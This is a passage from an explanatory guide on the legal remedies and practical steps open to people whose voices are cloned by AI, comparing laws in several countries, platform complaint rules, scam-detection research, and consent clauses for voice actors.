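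On September 30, after Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy promised to tackle abusive and nonconsensual images, the performers' union Equity (2026) asked her for personality rights that would cover AI replicas. It repeated the demand in an open letter on November 30, signed by Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Cate Blanchett, Judi Dench and Fry, among others. *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (Bryant, 2026) reports more than 6,000 signatures. *The Guardian* reported just over two dozen, presumably counting only the well-known names. The rest came from a public petition, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, which had reached 5,000 signatures by November 25.

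The letter asks for rights over "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness" for everyone, including performers and politicians. Its claim that there are currently no protections against digital replicas is exaggerated. Enser's phrase, "no direct protections", is more accurate. Under the union's plan, professional performers would get a property right that they could license for agreed uses and periods. Everyone could object to unauthorized replicas and false attribution. The customer in Leeds needs this right to object because nobody is likely to offer her a license.

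### When a voice is personal data, and what erasure can achieve

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any living person who can be identified from it. A voice recording is therefore personal data if someone can work out who is speaking from the sound, the words or the file name. A clone of a recognizable person's voice normally counts too, because the GDPR also covers false information about people.

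A company needs a legal ground to store or clone such a recording. For a commercial clone, the realistic grounds are the person's consent, a contract with that person, or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own interests. The perfume company in Lim's example would probably struggle to show that its interest in imitating Taylor Swift outweighs her interest in refusing.

Stricter rules apply to biometric data only if the company processes it to identify someone. A cloning company can argue that it isn't identifying anybody, as it might under the Illinois biometric law. Wandtke (2026) devotes a chapter to this question in a legal opinion published by the German actors' union BFFS. A person has a claim either way, because the ordinary rules already require a legal ground, but the answer affects how strong her claim is.

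Anyone can ask a company to erase their personal data. The request is free and doesn't require a lawyer, and the company should normally answer within a month. It must erase the data if it never had a legal ground for using it, or if the person withdraws the consent the company relied on and it has no other ground. If the company refuses, the person can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court. They can also claim compensation, including for distress, but have to prove that they suffered some harm.

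If an erasure request succeeds, the cloning service should delete the uploaded sample, the numbers derived from it and the saved voice profile, so customers can't use that profile to produce new speech. Erasure is harder with a general model trained on thousands of voices. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised in December 2024 that whether a trained model contains personal data depends on the model. Even if it does, removing one speaker's contribution is technically difficult. Erasure also doesn't delete clips that other people have already downloaded, although a company that published a clip must take reasonable steps to tell others handling the data about the request. Satirists and news organizations may be able to refuse a request because the regulation makes an exception for freedom of expression.

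The GDPR does not apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes. A man who clones his sister's voice for a joke at a family dinner is exempt, even if she objects, but he loses the exemption if he posts the clip on a public page. In 2003, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the household exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public website. A message to a few relatives is probably still exempt, but a post in a school's parent group with 300 members is harder to classify.

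The exemption covers the brother but not the company whose software he used. His sister can therefore ask the cloning service to delete her voice profile even when she has no claim against him. This will often be her most useful request, if she can find out which service he used and it complies with European law. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, but an authority can't easily collect a fine from a company with no office or money there.

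### Why a label is not a right to refuse

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, sets two main rules for cloned speech. Companies that provide audio generators must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial, though they had until December 2 to do this for systems already on the market. A business that publishes a deepfake must clearly tell listeners, by the time they first hear it, that AI made or altered it.

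The act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles an existing person, object, place or event and would falsely seem genuine. A good voice clone meets this definition. The duty to tell the audience doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. An obviously artistic or satirical work needs only a notice that doesn't spoil it. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a large company, 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

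These rules protect the people who hear a clone, not the person it imitates. If the perfume company announces at the start of its advertisement that AI generated the voice, it satisfies Article 50 even if Swift refused permission, and it would still need the announcement if she had agreed. She can report a missing label to a regulator, but the article doesn't let her demand a fee or have the advertisement withdrawn.

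According to the act's preamble, a correct label doesn't make a use lawful, so the company could still lose under another law. But a prominent label makes it harder to win any claim that depends on people being deceived. In Britain, it could weaken a passing off claim or a defamation claim like the one the *Neighbours* actors lost. To stop even an honestly labeled clone, a person needs a right in the voice itself, which in the EU usually comes from national law.

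### Bruce Willis's German voice

The German voice actor Manfred Lehmann dubs Bruce Willis, and many German speakers recognize his voice without having seen his face. The IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* (2025) quotes a description of his voice as "deep, multi-faceted, powerful, very manly, very striking". A YouTuber with about 190,000 subscribers and an online shop used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice to narrate two videos. Both were about the German government of the time, according to FGvW's *The individual voice in the crosshairs of Artificial Intelligence*.

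Lehmann sued. The YouTuber replied that he had bought the AI voice and so had the right to use it, particularly for satire. On August 20, 2025, the Berlin Regional Court ruled for Lehmann.

The court relied on the general right of personality, which German judges have derived from the constitution. It protects several aspects of a person's identity, including the voice. The judges accepted that the videos didn't contain Lehmann's actual voice, but they treated an AI imitation like one by a human impersonator (judgment quoted in PPC Land, 2025). German courts had already protected voices against human imitators, so the judges didn't need a new rule for AI. They also found that the similarity would mislead a significant part of the audience.

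The satire defense also failed. Härting's *Voice clones by AI in court* explains that the judges gave more weight to Lehmann's economic interest in his voice. This seems right on the facts, because the videos were about the government and could have made the same points in any voice. Using his voice would have been easier to justify in a video that made fun of Lehmann or of Bruce Willis films.

The judges awarded Lehmann €4,000, or €2,000 for each video, plus legal fees. They based the amount on how recognizable he is, the size of the channel and usual market rates. The €4,000 was legally a repayment under the rules on unjust enrichment, although PPC Land's *German court rules AI voice cloning violates personality rights* calls it damages. The YouTuber had saved the license fee he should have paid, so he had to hand over its value. Lehmann didn't have to prove that he had lost work or that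 the YouTuber had acted in bad faith. So someone who buys a clone from a website and assumes it is legal can still owe money to the person it imitates.

Everyone has a general right of personality, but this remedy is worth less to people the public doesn't know. A court would probably set a low license fee for an unknown speaker, and she might struggle to prove that anyone took the clone for her. She could still ask a court to stop the use if people who know her recognize the voice. Suing carries less financial risk than in the American examples, because the losing party in Germany generally reimburses the winner's legal fees on a statutory scale that rises with the value of the claim. Other German courts don't have to follow the Berlin ruling, but its reasoning extends an established rule.

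### Denmark's proposal and two criminal laws

In 2025 the Danish government proposed a more explicit right. Its draft amendment to the Copyright Act would let anyone object when others publish a realistic digital imitation of their appearance, voice or other personal features without consent. The right would last until 50 years after the person's death, and a separate provision would protect performers against imitations of their performances. The draft exempts satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is disinformation that seriously threatens other people's rights or interests.

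Under the Danish draft, a person wouldn't have to be famous or prove that a clone deceived anyone about an endorsement. They could demand its removal and claim compensation under ordinary Danish rules. The draft covers only publication, so it wouldn't stop someone from making a clone and keeping it private.

It is unclear whether the proposed Danish amendment is in force. The government planned for it to take effect on March 31, 2026. In July, CMS relayed a news report that listed Denmark, France, Italy and the Netherlands as countries that already have "effective laws" on personality rights. But Denmark already gave some protection to a person's image before the amendment was proposed, so the report doesn't establish that the amendment has taken effect. A claimant would need to check the current text of the Danish Copyright Act before relying on the new right.

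France and Italy also use criminal law. Article 226-8 of the French criminal code, which Onwurah cites as a model, makes it an offense to share AI-generated audio of a person's words without consent, unless it is obvious or expressly stated that the content is artificial. The maximum penalty for publishing it online is two years in prison and a €45,000 fine. Since October 2025, Italy has imposed one to five years in prison for causing someone unjust harm by spreading AI-falsified images, videos or voices that could pass for real. Neither offense requires the victim to be famous. Someone who clearly labels a clip as artificial does not commit the French offense, and might not commit the Italian one either, because the label makes the clip less likely to deceive.

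### A Chinese voice artist and five companies

The Beijing Internet Court ruled on a cloned voice more than a year before the court in Berlin. The claimant was a voice artist surnamed Yin, who had recorded audiobooks for a media company. She later noticed her voice narrating videos she had not worked on and traced it to a text-to-speech app.

The voice had reached the app through a chain of companies. The media company owned the copyright in Yin's recordings and gave some of them to a software company, with permission to use and modify them commercially. The software company used one of her recordings to make an AI voice and sold it through a cloud platform. The app's operator got the voice through a reseller. Yin sued all five companies, and the court ruled in April 2024.

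China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, applies its rules on a person's portrait to their voice, as far as those rules fit. The judges held that this protection covers an AI voice if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with a particular person by its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. They decided that the clone of Yin's voice met this test. They also held that only Yin could give permission to clone her voice, even though the media company owned the copyright in the recordings.

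The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay her 250,000 yuan, or about $35,000. It also told the software company and the app's operator to apologize. The operator, the cloud platform and the reseller didn't have to pay because the judges found they weren't at fault. Unlike the YouTuber in Berlin, the app's operator in Beijing avoided paying damages because it had bought the AI voice from someone else. It therefore helps a claimant in China to find out who made the clone, because later users may not owe her money.

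The ruling is especially useful to working voice artists because recognition by people in their field can be enough, even if they aren't widely known. A private person whose voice is known only to friends and family would have to ask a court to extend the ruling. Yin's situation was much like that of Lehrman and Sage in New York, but her case ended with an order to pay her, while theirs stalled in Lovo's bankruptcy.

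### Canada and India

In Canada, the available claims depend on the province. Ontario courts recognize a claim for appropriation of personality, which has mostly helped people whose image has commercial value, such as athletes. Manitoba, Saskatchewan, and Newfoundland and Labrador have privacy statutes that cover the use of someone's voice in advertising, and claimants there don't have to prove a financial loss.

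Quebec probably offers the strongest claim of any Canadian province to someone who isn't famous. Its Civil Code treats using a person's voice as an invasion of privacy, unless the purpose is to legitimately inform the public. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an award of C$2,000 to a Quebec teenager, who wasn't a celebrity, after an arts magazine published without her permission a photograph of her sitting on some steps. That case was about an image, and a company could still argue that a clone is not the person's own voice, as it might in California.

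India has no statute on digital replicas, but its courts have been quick to help film stars and singers. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh a temporary order against several companies, including some that offered tools to convert other recordings into his voice. Judges in such cases usually rely on some combination of privacy, publicity rights and passing off. The orders are often broad, but judges grant them before any trial, and nearly all the claimants are celebrities. A private person could argue that her right to privacy also covers her voice, but she would have little precedent to cite and would need the money to go to court.

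The table compares the main claims in each place.

| Country | Claim | Is fame needed? | Main remedies | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Passing off | A reputation with customers, possibly a local one | Damages, court orders | Cost, and little precedent on voices |
| Britain | Defamation or misuse of private information | No | Damages, court orders | Neither covers a harmless advertisement |
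| EU and Britain | Data protection | No | Erasure, compensation for proven harm | Household exemption, foreign services |
| EU | Article 50 of the AI Act | No | Labels, fines paid to the authorities | The person imitated cannot use it to refuse |
| Germany | General right of personality | No, but it raises the license fee | License fee, court orders | An unknown speaker may recover little |
| Denmark | Proposed right against digital imitations | No | Removal, compensation | Uncertain whether it is in force |
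| France | Criminal offense of sharing unlabeled AI content | No | Prosecution, with a fine or prison | A clear label is a defense |
| China | Voice protection under the Civil Code | No, but the public or people in the field must recognize the voice | Damages, apology, court orders | Companies that weren't at fault may owe nothing |
| Canada | Appropriation of personality or provincial privacy law | Often in Ontario, not in Quebec | Damages, court orders | The law varies by province and is largely untested on clones |
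| India | Personality rights developed by judges | In practice, usually | Temporary orders, removal | No statute, and few precedents for private people |

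## What to do when a cloned voice is already in use

A cloned recording can reach a whole school or family in an evening, while a lawsuit takes months or years, so someone who finds a clone of her voice should act before she knows whether she has a legal claim. She should save the evidence, work out what harm the clone is doing, and complain to whoever can stop that harm, none of which requires a lawyer.

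### Save the evidence before complaining

A complaint can lead to the loss of evidence. According to YouTube's *Submit a Privacy Complaint against AI-generated or other synthetic or altered content*, the platform notifies the uploader, who can then remove or edit the video. That is fine if the person whose voice was cloned only wants the clip gone, but if she later goes to the police or a court, she will have to prove what was in it.

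A person whose voice has been cloned should save the audio or video file and write down its full web address, the date and time they found it, and the account's name. A screen recording that starts on the account's profile and ends with the clip playing links the clip to the account. They should also save comments from people who believed the clip. If the clone arrived by email, they should keep the original message, because forwarding it can strip out information that helps the police trace the sender.

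The exception is sexual content that seems to show someone under 18, which she should not copy because possessing it can be a crime. She should instead note its web address and report it to the platform and the police.

### Match the complaint to the harm

Platforms and authorities sort complaints by type of harm, so they may not act on a complaint that a clip is fake if it doesn't identify the harm. The table gives a starting point for each common type.

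| What the clone does | Where to start | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Asks relatives or customers for money | The payer's bank, then the police | The bank's complaints process |
| Makes her seem to say something damaging | The platform's complaint form, and a written denial to her employer | A defamation claim |
| Speaks in a sexual image or video | The platform's form for intimate images | The police, or in the US the Federal Trade Commission |
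| Advertises a product | The platform's form for reporting ads, and a letter to the business | A claim over the voice itself |
| Sings a song or hosts a podcast | The streaming service's likeness or impersonation form | The distributor that delivered the song |

She should also warn the people the clone might fool. A message to her family takes a minute and may prevent more harm than any complaint to a platform.

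If she can find out which company's software made the clone, she can also complain to that company. Google has a form for reporting likenesses made with its own AI tools, but it does not accept audio files as evidence. For a clone made with another company's tool, Google tells people to look up that company's policy.

### Complaining to the four platforms

YouTube, Spotify, Meta and TikTok all have rules that can apply to a voice clone, but the rules differ on who can complain. None of the rules described here sets a deadline for removing an ordinary voice clone.

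| Platform | Who can complain | What the complaint should show | What the platform promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The person imitated, or in some cases a parent, guardian or lawyer | The clip is realistic and synthetic, and other people can tell who it imitates | To send updates by email and keep her name from the uploader |
| Spotify | The artist, podcast creator or host, or for music someone acting for the artist | The voice is recognizably theirs and they gave no permission | To review every music claim and remove content that breaks the rule |
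| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Anyone for a fake account, but only the person herself for some kinds of manipulated content | Depends on which rule the content breaks | To remove content that breaks a specific rule |
| TikTok | Any user | The clip uses a private person's likeness without consent | To show the outcome in the app |

YouTube applies its privacy guidelines worldwide, even to videos that are legal in the complainant's country. Its reviewers consider whether the clip is realistic, whether the uploader labeled it as synthetic, and whether it is parody or is in the public interest. They also consider whether it shows a well-known person doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product.

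A private person may find it hardest to show that she is "uniquely identifiable". Other people must be able to recognize her, and a first name without context probably won't be enough. The form asks for timestamps and a description of her appearance or actions, which works better for a video that shows her than for a voice over a black screen. It would help to point to anything else that identifies her, such as her surname in the title, her workplace in the script or a comment from a colleague who recognized her.

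She should also file the complaint herself. YouTube's form lets people report on behalf of a coworker or friend, but under its guidelines YouTube rejects complaints from coworkers and most relatives, including spouses. If a whole channel uses her voice to look as if she runs or approves it, she can also request its removal under YouTube's *Impersonation policy*.

YouTube also scans videos for copies of people's faces if they sign up and verify their identity, but the tool doesn't search for voices. According to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*, YouTube hoped to add audio in 2026, and until then people whose voices have been cloned have to find the clips themselves and report them through the privacy form.

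Spotify's rules are clearer but cover fewer people. Spotify removes songs that clone an artist's voice without permission, even if the credits never mention the artist (*Music that impersonates another artist's voice*). The artist can report the song by choosing "Publicity / Likeness" on the legal form. Someone whose voice has been cloned in a fake podcast can report it by choosing "Impersonation" and then "Podcast" (*Podcast content that impersonates another creator’s likeness*). Both rules allow some parody. A teacher who has never made a podcast doesn't clearly count as a "creator or host", but she could try the podcast form and also use Spotify's general form, which is open to everyone (*Reporting content*).

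Meta is the hardest of the four for a private person, because it has several narrow rules instead of one about voice clones. Its *Authentic Identity Representation* bars accounts that use someone's name, image or likeness to deceive people, but a clone posted from an account under another name may not break that rule. *Bullying and Harassment* protects private adults from "unwanted manipulated imagery" if they report it themselves, but it is unclear whether a cloned voice counts as imagery when the picture is genuine or there is no picture. *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices* mentions misuse of a famous person's image, but not of a private person's voice.

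Famous people also get more automatic help. Meta (2026) has a program that protects the images of more than 500,000 public figures from being used in scam advertisements, and it has sued advertisers in Brazil who used altered images and voices of celebrities. Other people mostly have to notice the fake and report it. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* criticizes Meta for not treating the fabrication of someone's likeness without consent as a harm in itself. That criticism seems fair, since a harmless-sounding clone of a private person's voice could easily fall outside all of Meta's rules.

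TikTok has the best rule for private people, at least on paper. The guidelines in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) define likeness to include a person's voice and ban using the likeness of "private figures" without consent. Private figures are everyone under 18 and adults who aren't public figures. An AI label doesn't excuse the use, although TikTok allows humor and art. Public figures get less protection, mainly against fakes that mislead people about matters such as endorsements or crimes. TikTok has since revised its guidelines, and ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* lists a version dated September 24, 2026, so a complainant should quote the current wording.

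Under TikTok's *Misleading and false content* (2025), the company removes ads that use a private person's likeness without permission once it becomes aware of them. In July 2026, TikTok was also testing a search tool with some American creators, but Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes* describes the tool as matching faces.

### If the platform does nothing

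Even when a platform promises to review complaints, a person may not look at them soon. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its decisions, described one such failure in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. In September 2025, someone posted an eight-second video on Instagram that reportedly used AI to impersonate a woman. Two users reported it, and one of them, a friend of the woman, also appealed, but nobody at Meta reviewed the post until the Board asked about it. The Board ordered the video removed in June 2026, about nine months after it was posted.

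Meta told the Board that it would have removed the video if the woman had reported it herself. She had already closed her account. The Board recommended letting people name trusted friends who could report on their behalf, but Meta doesn't have to follow its recommendations. For now, someone in her position should report the video herself, even if friends have already reported it.

The Oversight Board found a similar problem with a deepfake endorsement on Facebook that had more than 600,000 views. Meta had disabled the paid ad but left up the ordinary post it came from. Someone who finds a cloned voice in an ad should therefore report the ad and the post separately.

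If a platform rejects a complaint, she should appeal and say which of its rules the clip breaks. Users of Facebook and Instagram can then apply to the Oversight Board, though it takes very few cases. People in the EU have a better option under the Digital Services Act, which lets them take the dispute to a certified outside body. This usually costs little or nothing, but the platform doesn't have to accept the result. If the clip is still causing serious harm, the next step is a lawyer's letter based on one of the civil claims described earlier.

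### Why the 48-hour rule doesn't cover a voice

The main American law on quick removal is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes. Giella explains that it also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal requirement took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it.

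The act applies only to an "intimate visual depiction", which means a picture or video. If someone makes a fake nude video of a nurse and adds her cloned voice, the platform must remove the video because of what it shows. The 48-hour rule doesn't cover an audio-only clip of her cloned voice describing sex acts, even though it may humiliate her just as badly. It also doesn't cover a fake voicemail in which she insults her patients.

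A valid request must be signed, identify the image, state that the person didn't consent to its publication and include contact details. The platform must then make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. If it misses the deadline, the person can complain to the FTC but can't sue the platform under the act. Britain also has a 48-hour limit and India a 24-hour one, according to the Oversight Board, but both concern sexual or intimate content. A general duty to remove ordinary voice clones is still only a proposal in the United States.

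### Don't trust your ears

Requests for money in a cloned voice often come by phone, and the person who answers has to decide quickly whether the voice is real. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how well people can do this. They used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from only two recordings each. Then 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical listener answered "same" 83 percent of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11 percent.

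Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. On average, they missed 39 percent of the clones and mistook 33 percent of the real voices for AI. Mistaking real voices for AI matters because most calls from relatives are genuine. Suppose someone with these error rates receives 1,000 urgent calls from relatives, of which 10 are clones. She would correctly suspect about six of the clones, but also about 323 real relatives.

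The listeners judged unfamiliar voices from clips averaging about five seconds. People may do better with a voice they know well or a longer call, but they may do worse on a real scam call if the line is poor or they are frightened.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even worse performance. Two of their three experiments, each with 50 listeners, included clones. In one, listeners judged 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices to be human. In the other, the figures were 70 and 72 percent. The researchers had edited breaths and background noise out of all the recordings, which may have removed useful clues. In 2024, the head of audio at a London voice agency told Booth, technology editor of *The Guardian*, that a cloned voice takes "a very repetitive breath". But breathing is a poor clue, since scammers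 can edit recordings too.

Brief training doesn't seem to help people recognize fake speech. In a 2026 experiment, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech, but the listeners got no better at identifying it.

Hanging up and calling back is a much better test, because it doesn't depend on how the voice sounds. The person who got the call should dial a number she already has, not one the caller gives her. If nobody answers, she can try another relative who might know where the supposed caller is. A family can also agree on a secret word, which the FBI recommended in December 2024. The word shouldn't be something anyone could find on social media, and whoever answers the phone should ask for it without giving hints.

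### When someone has already paid

Anyone who sent money because of a cloned voice should call their bank immediately, because it may be able to stop or recall the payment. The account holder has to make this call. If a clone of a woman's voice persuades her father to send £5,000, he is the bank's customer and the victim of the fraud, but she can help by giving the police evidence that the voice was fake.

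A scam victim's chance of getting money back depends heavily on the country. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse people who were tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule doesn't cover international transfers, cash or cryptocurrency, and a bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent. American law mainly protects people against transfers they didn't authorize, so a bank can usually refuse to refund customers who were deceived into sending the money themselves.

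Impersonation scams cause large losses, but it is hard to tell how much voice clones contribute. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the FTC. That total covers scammers posing as officials, companies and relatives by any method, including calls and texts, and doesn't separate out cloned voices. In Britain, the banking association UK Finance counted £450.7 million in losses in 2024 from scams in which people sent the money themselves. Only part of that total came from impersonation, and it doesn't separate out AI voices either.

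Surveys don't reliably fill the gap. Booth reported in 2024 that, according to Starling Bank, 28 percent of people had been the target of a voice-cloning scam in the past year. The listening experiments give reason to doubt such figures, since some people will have spoken to a clone without noticing and others will have mistaken an ordinary scammer for one.

### What American authorities can do about it

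The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, bans posing as a business or a government agency. It lets the FTC take impostors to federal court, seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation and try to recover money for their victims. The version that took effect in 2024 covers a scammer who clones a bank employee's voice to pose as the bank, but not one who clones a grandson's voice, although he still commits fraud. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to impersonation of individuals.

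The rule doesn't let victims sue. They can report a scam on the FTC's website, but the agency uses reports to look for patterns and doesn't resolve individual complaints. A victim may get some money back if the FTC later wins a case against that scammer and can find the money.

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ruled that AI-generated voices in robocalls, including cloned ones, are "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on unwanted calls. Callers who use them therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent. The FCC can fine violators, and state attorneys general can sue them.

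Recipients can sue under this law for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. But they have to find the caller, and the law gives nothing to the person whose voice was cloned. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial judges don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the law in such cases, so a defendant can argue that a clone isn't an artificial voice. That argument seems weak when software produced the whole message.

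The FCC issued its ruling shortly after a robocall imitating President Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, a magician made the recording for $150 with a tool that cost as little as $5 a month. The FCC fined Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for using a false caller ID, not for the cloned voice. The company that transmitted the calls received a $1 million fine. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025.

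### The principal in Pikesville

Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, had little chance to stop the fake recording of his voice before it spread. In January 2024 someone emailed it from an anonymous account to a few members of the school's staff. One teacher told police that she had sent it to news organizations, a civil rights group and a student who she knew would spread it quickly. It soon spread across social media. Eiswert received threats, the school system put him on leave, and police guarded his home.

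Eiswert denied making the remarks, and his union said that AI had probably produced them, but proving it took much longer. One forensic analyst found traces of AI-generated speech, along with background noise added for realism. A second expert, Hany Farid, who later co-wrote the Barrington study, concluded that someone had spliced several recordings together.

The experts could show the recording was fake, but police found a suspect through the original email. Google's records linked the anonymous account to Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. Police said Eiswert had been investigating him over a payment of about $1,900 to his roommate. They arrested Darien in late April, more than three months after the recording appeared.

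In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict him but doesn't admit guilt. He was convicted of disrupting school operations, a misdemeanor, and sentenced to four months in jail. Prosecutors had also charged him with theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness, but none of the charges was for cloning a voice.

The conviction didn't compensate Eiswert for the damage to his reputation. A criminal court in Maryland can order an offender to repay certain direct losses, such as lost wages, but not to pay for humiliation. He needed a civil claim for that, and Maryland allows only one year to sue for defamation. Waiting for the criminal case to finish would have meant missing the deadline.

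A defamation claim would be strongest against whoever made the recording. A Maryland appeals court held in 1975 that a high school principal is a public official, so Eiswert would have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. The maker knew the recording was fake, but many of the people who shared it believed it. If the maker could pay, Eiswert could recover damages from them for lost income, distress and harm to his reputation, but he could probably recover nothing from most of the people who spread the recording.

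An employer usually has more money than the employee who cloned the voice. Eiswert sued the school system in early 2025. To win, he would have to prove that the school system itself did something wrong, such as hiring Darien carelessly. Maryland's county school boards can also claim immunity from damages above $400,000 or the limit of their insurance.

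## How to control consent before a voice is cloned

A person usually has more control over a voice clone before it exists than afterward, because a company that needs her recordings or signature may have to accept her terms. This mostly helps people who are paid to speak. Someone who copies a stranger's voice from a video doesn't ask first, so any check the cloning service makes may be the only obstacle.

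### Where a person can still refuse

A voice actor's best chance to control how her voice is used is before a recording session. She should ask who the client is and what the recordings are for, and get the answers in writing. Even informal messages can help. The contract claim against Lovo survived because of what the company's people had allegedly written to the actors on Fiverr.

Recordings from older jobs can also cause disputes. In May 2025 the Scottish voice actor Gayanne Potter objected to ScotRail's use of a synthetic train announcer that the technology company ReadSpeaker had made from her 2021 recordings. She said she had understood that the recordings were for accessibility and e-learning software. A written list of permitted uses might have prevented the dispute.

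Consent is harder to refuse when a job depends on it. *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin from SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and broadcasters, says that a producer can decline to hire a performer who won't agree to a digital replica. Most employees will therefore do better to negotiate limits than to refuse. A teacher whose school records her lessons should check her contract and the school's policies for words such as "simulate" and "likeness".

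A user can't negotiate an app's terms of service, so she can only look for a setting that keeps her recordings out of AI training, or not use the app. If she signs up with a cloning service to copy her own voice, she should find out whether other customers can use the clone and whether closing her account deletes it. If somebody else uploads her voice, she never sees the terms.

### What a consent clause should specify

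| Term | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The project, and any uses the speaker rules out, such as political messages |
| Duration | The last date for making new audio, and the last date for playing it |
| Languages | Each language by name, because a clone can speak languages she doesn't |
| Training | Whether the company may use her recordings to train any other AI system |
| Resale | Who else may use the clone, including anyone who buys the company |
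| Payment | A fee for what the clone does, in addition to the fee for the session |
| Withdrawal | When she can stop the company from making new audio, and how much notice she must give |
| Deletion | What the company must delete, by when, and how it will confirm this |

Suppose a production company hires a narrator for a museum's audio guide and sends her this invented clause:

> The Artist grants the Company the perpetual, worldwide right to use, modify and simulate the Artist's voice in any medium and for any purpose, and to permit others to do so.

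The company could use her clone to advertise a casino in 2040 and owe her nothing more. She could send back something like this:

> The Company may clone the Artist's voice only to correct or update the English and Spanish audio guides to the Harbor Museum. The Company may make new audio until December 31, 2028, from scripts that the Artist has approved in writing, and will pay her $600 for each script. It will not use her recordings or the clone to train any other AI system. It will not let anyone else, including a buyer of the Company, use them without her written consent. The Artist may withdraw permission for new audio on 30 days' notice. Within 30 days after permission ends, the Company will delete the clone and her voice samples and confirm this in writing. The museum may play finished guides until December 31, 2030.

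The $600 is one and a half times her session fee, assuming she charges $400. ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) reports that advertisers under that contract owe at least one and a half times the minimum session fee, plus the usual fees for running the commercial, when they use a replica for a performance the actor would otherwise have given in person. A narrator outside the union can cite that rate in negotiations, though she isn't entitled to it under the contract.

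The company will probably object most to the withdrawal term, since it doesn't want to plan a project around a voice it could lose in a month. She could offer to withdraw only if the company breaks the agreement. She should be more reluctant to give up the ban on training, because removing one speaker from a general model is harder than deleting a single clone.

The term about a buyer matters because voice models could be among the assets that Lovo's bankruptcy trustee tries to sell. Bankruptcy law can override some contract terms, so the clause may not be fully enforceable, but without it her case would be even weaker.

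### The California and New York laws on vague clauses

California (AB 2602) and New York both passed laws in 2024 that can cancel a clause like the museum company's first draft. Both laws cancel a clause only if it allows a digital replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person lacked the right kind of representation when she agreed to it.

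Davis Wright Tremaine's *State Laws Regulating AI in Entertainment Industry* (2025) quotes AB 2602's author's example of a clause the law would make unenforceable, which begins "Player consents to the use of Player's name, voice (actual or simulated)". A vague clause can still be enforceable if the use fits the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording. The museum company could probably use a clone to fix a mispronounced name in the guide, but not to sell casino chips.

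Neither law is limited to actors. New York's law, published by the New York State Senate as *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), covers any agreement for "personal or professional services", and California's wording is the same. A lecturer or a call center worker could therefore qualify. Someone who accepts an app's terms of service probably couldn't, because she is a customer and isn't working for the company.

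The representation condition limits the laws more. A union member generally can't use them if her union's contract expressly deals with replicas. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, someone in California also can't use the law if her own lawyer negotiated the replica rights and she signed or initialed clearly stated commercial terms. She could therefore be worse off with a bad lawyer than with none. New York's version contains a confusing extra "not", so it's unclear whether a company needs both the lawyer and the clear terms to enforce a vague clause, as in California, or only the clear terms.

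The two laws also treat old contracts differently. California's applies to new performances recorded since January 1, 2025, even if the contract is older, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*. New York's applies only to contracts signed or changed on or after that date. If a narrator signed a vague clause in 2019 and the company first cloned her voice in 2026, she could use California's law but not New York's.

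A company might also argue that the clone isn't replacing her work. If it uses her voice to greet a million callers by name, it can say it would never have hired a person to do that. Courts may reject this argument, but the wording leaves room for it.

Training is a bigger gap. LegiScan's *CA AB2602* shows that AB 2602 originally covered clauses letting a company train generative AI on someone's voice, but the legislature dropped that part. New York's law doesn't mention training either. Neither law sets a fine or gives the speaker damages. Each removes the company's argument that she agreed, but she would still need a publicity claim or another lawsuit to get paid.

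Novika Ishar, an entertainment lawyer, told Giella that for now protection depends on having "a union, a label or a lawyer". These two laws are mainly for people who have none of those.

### What SAG-AFTRA's members won in 2026

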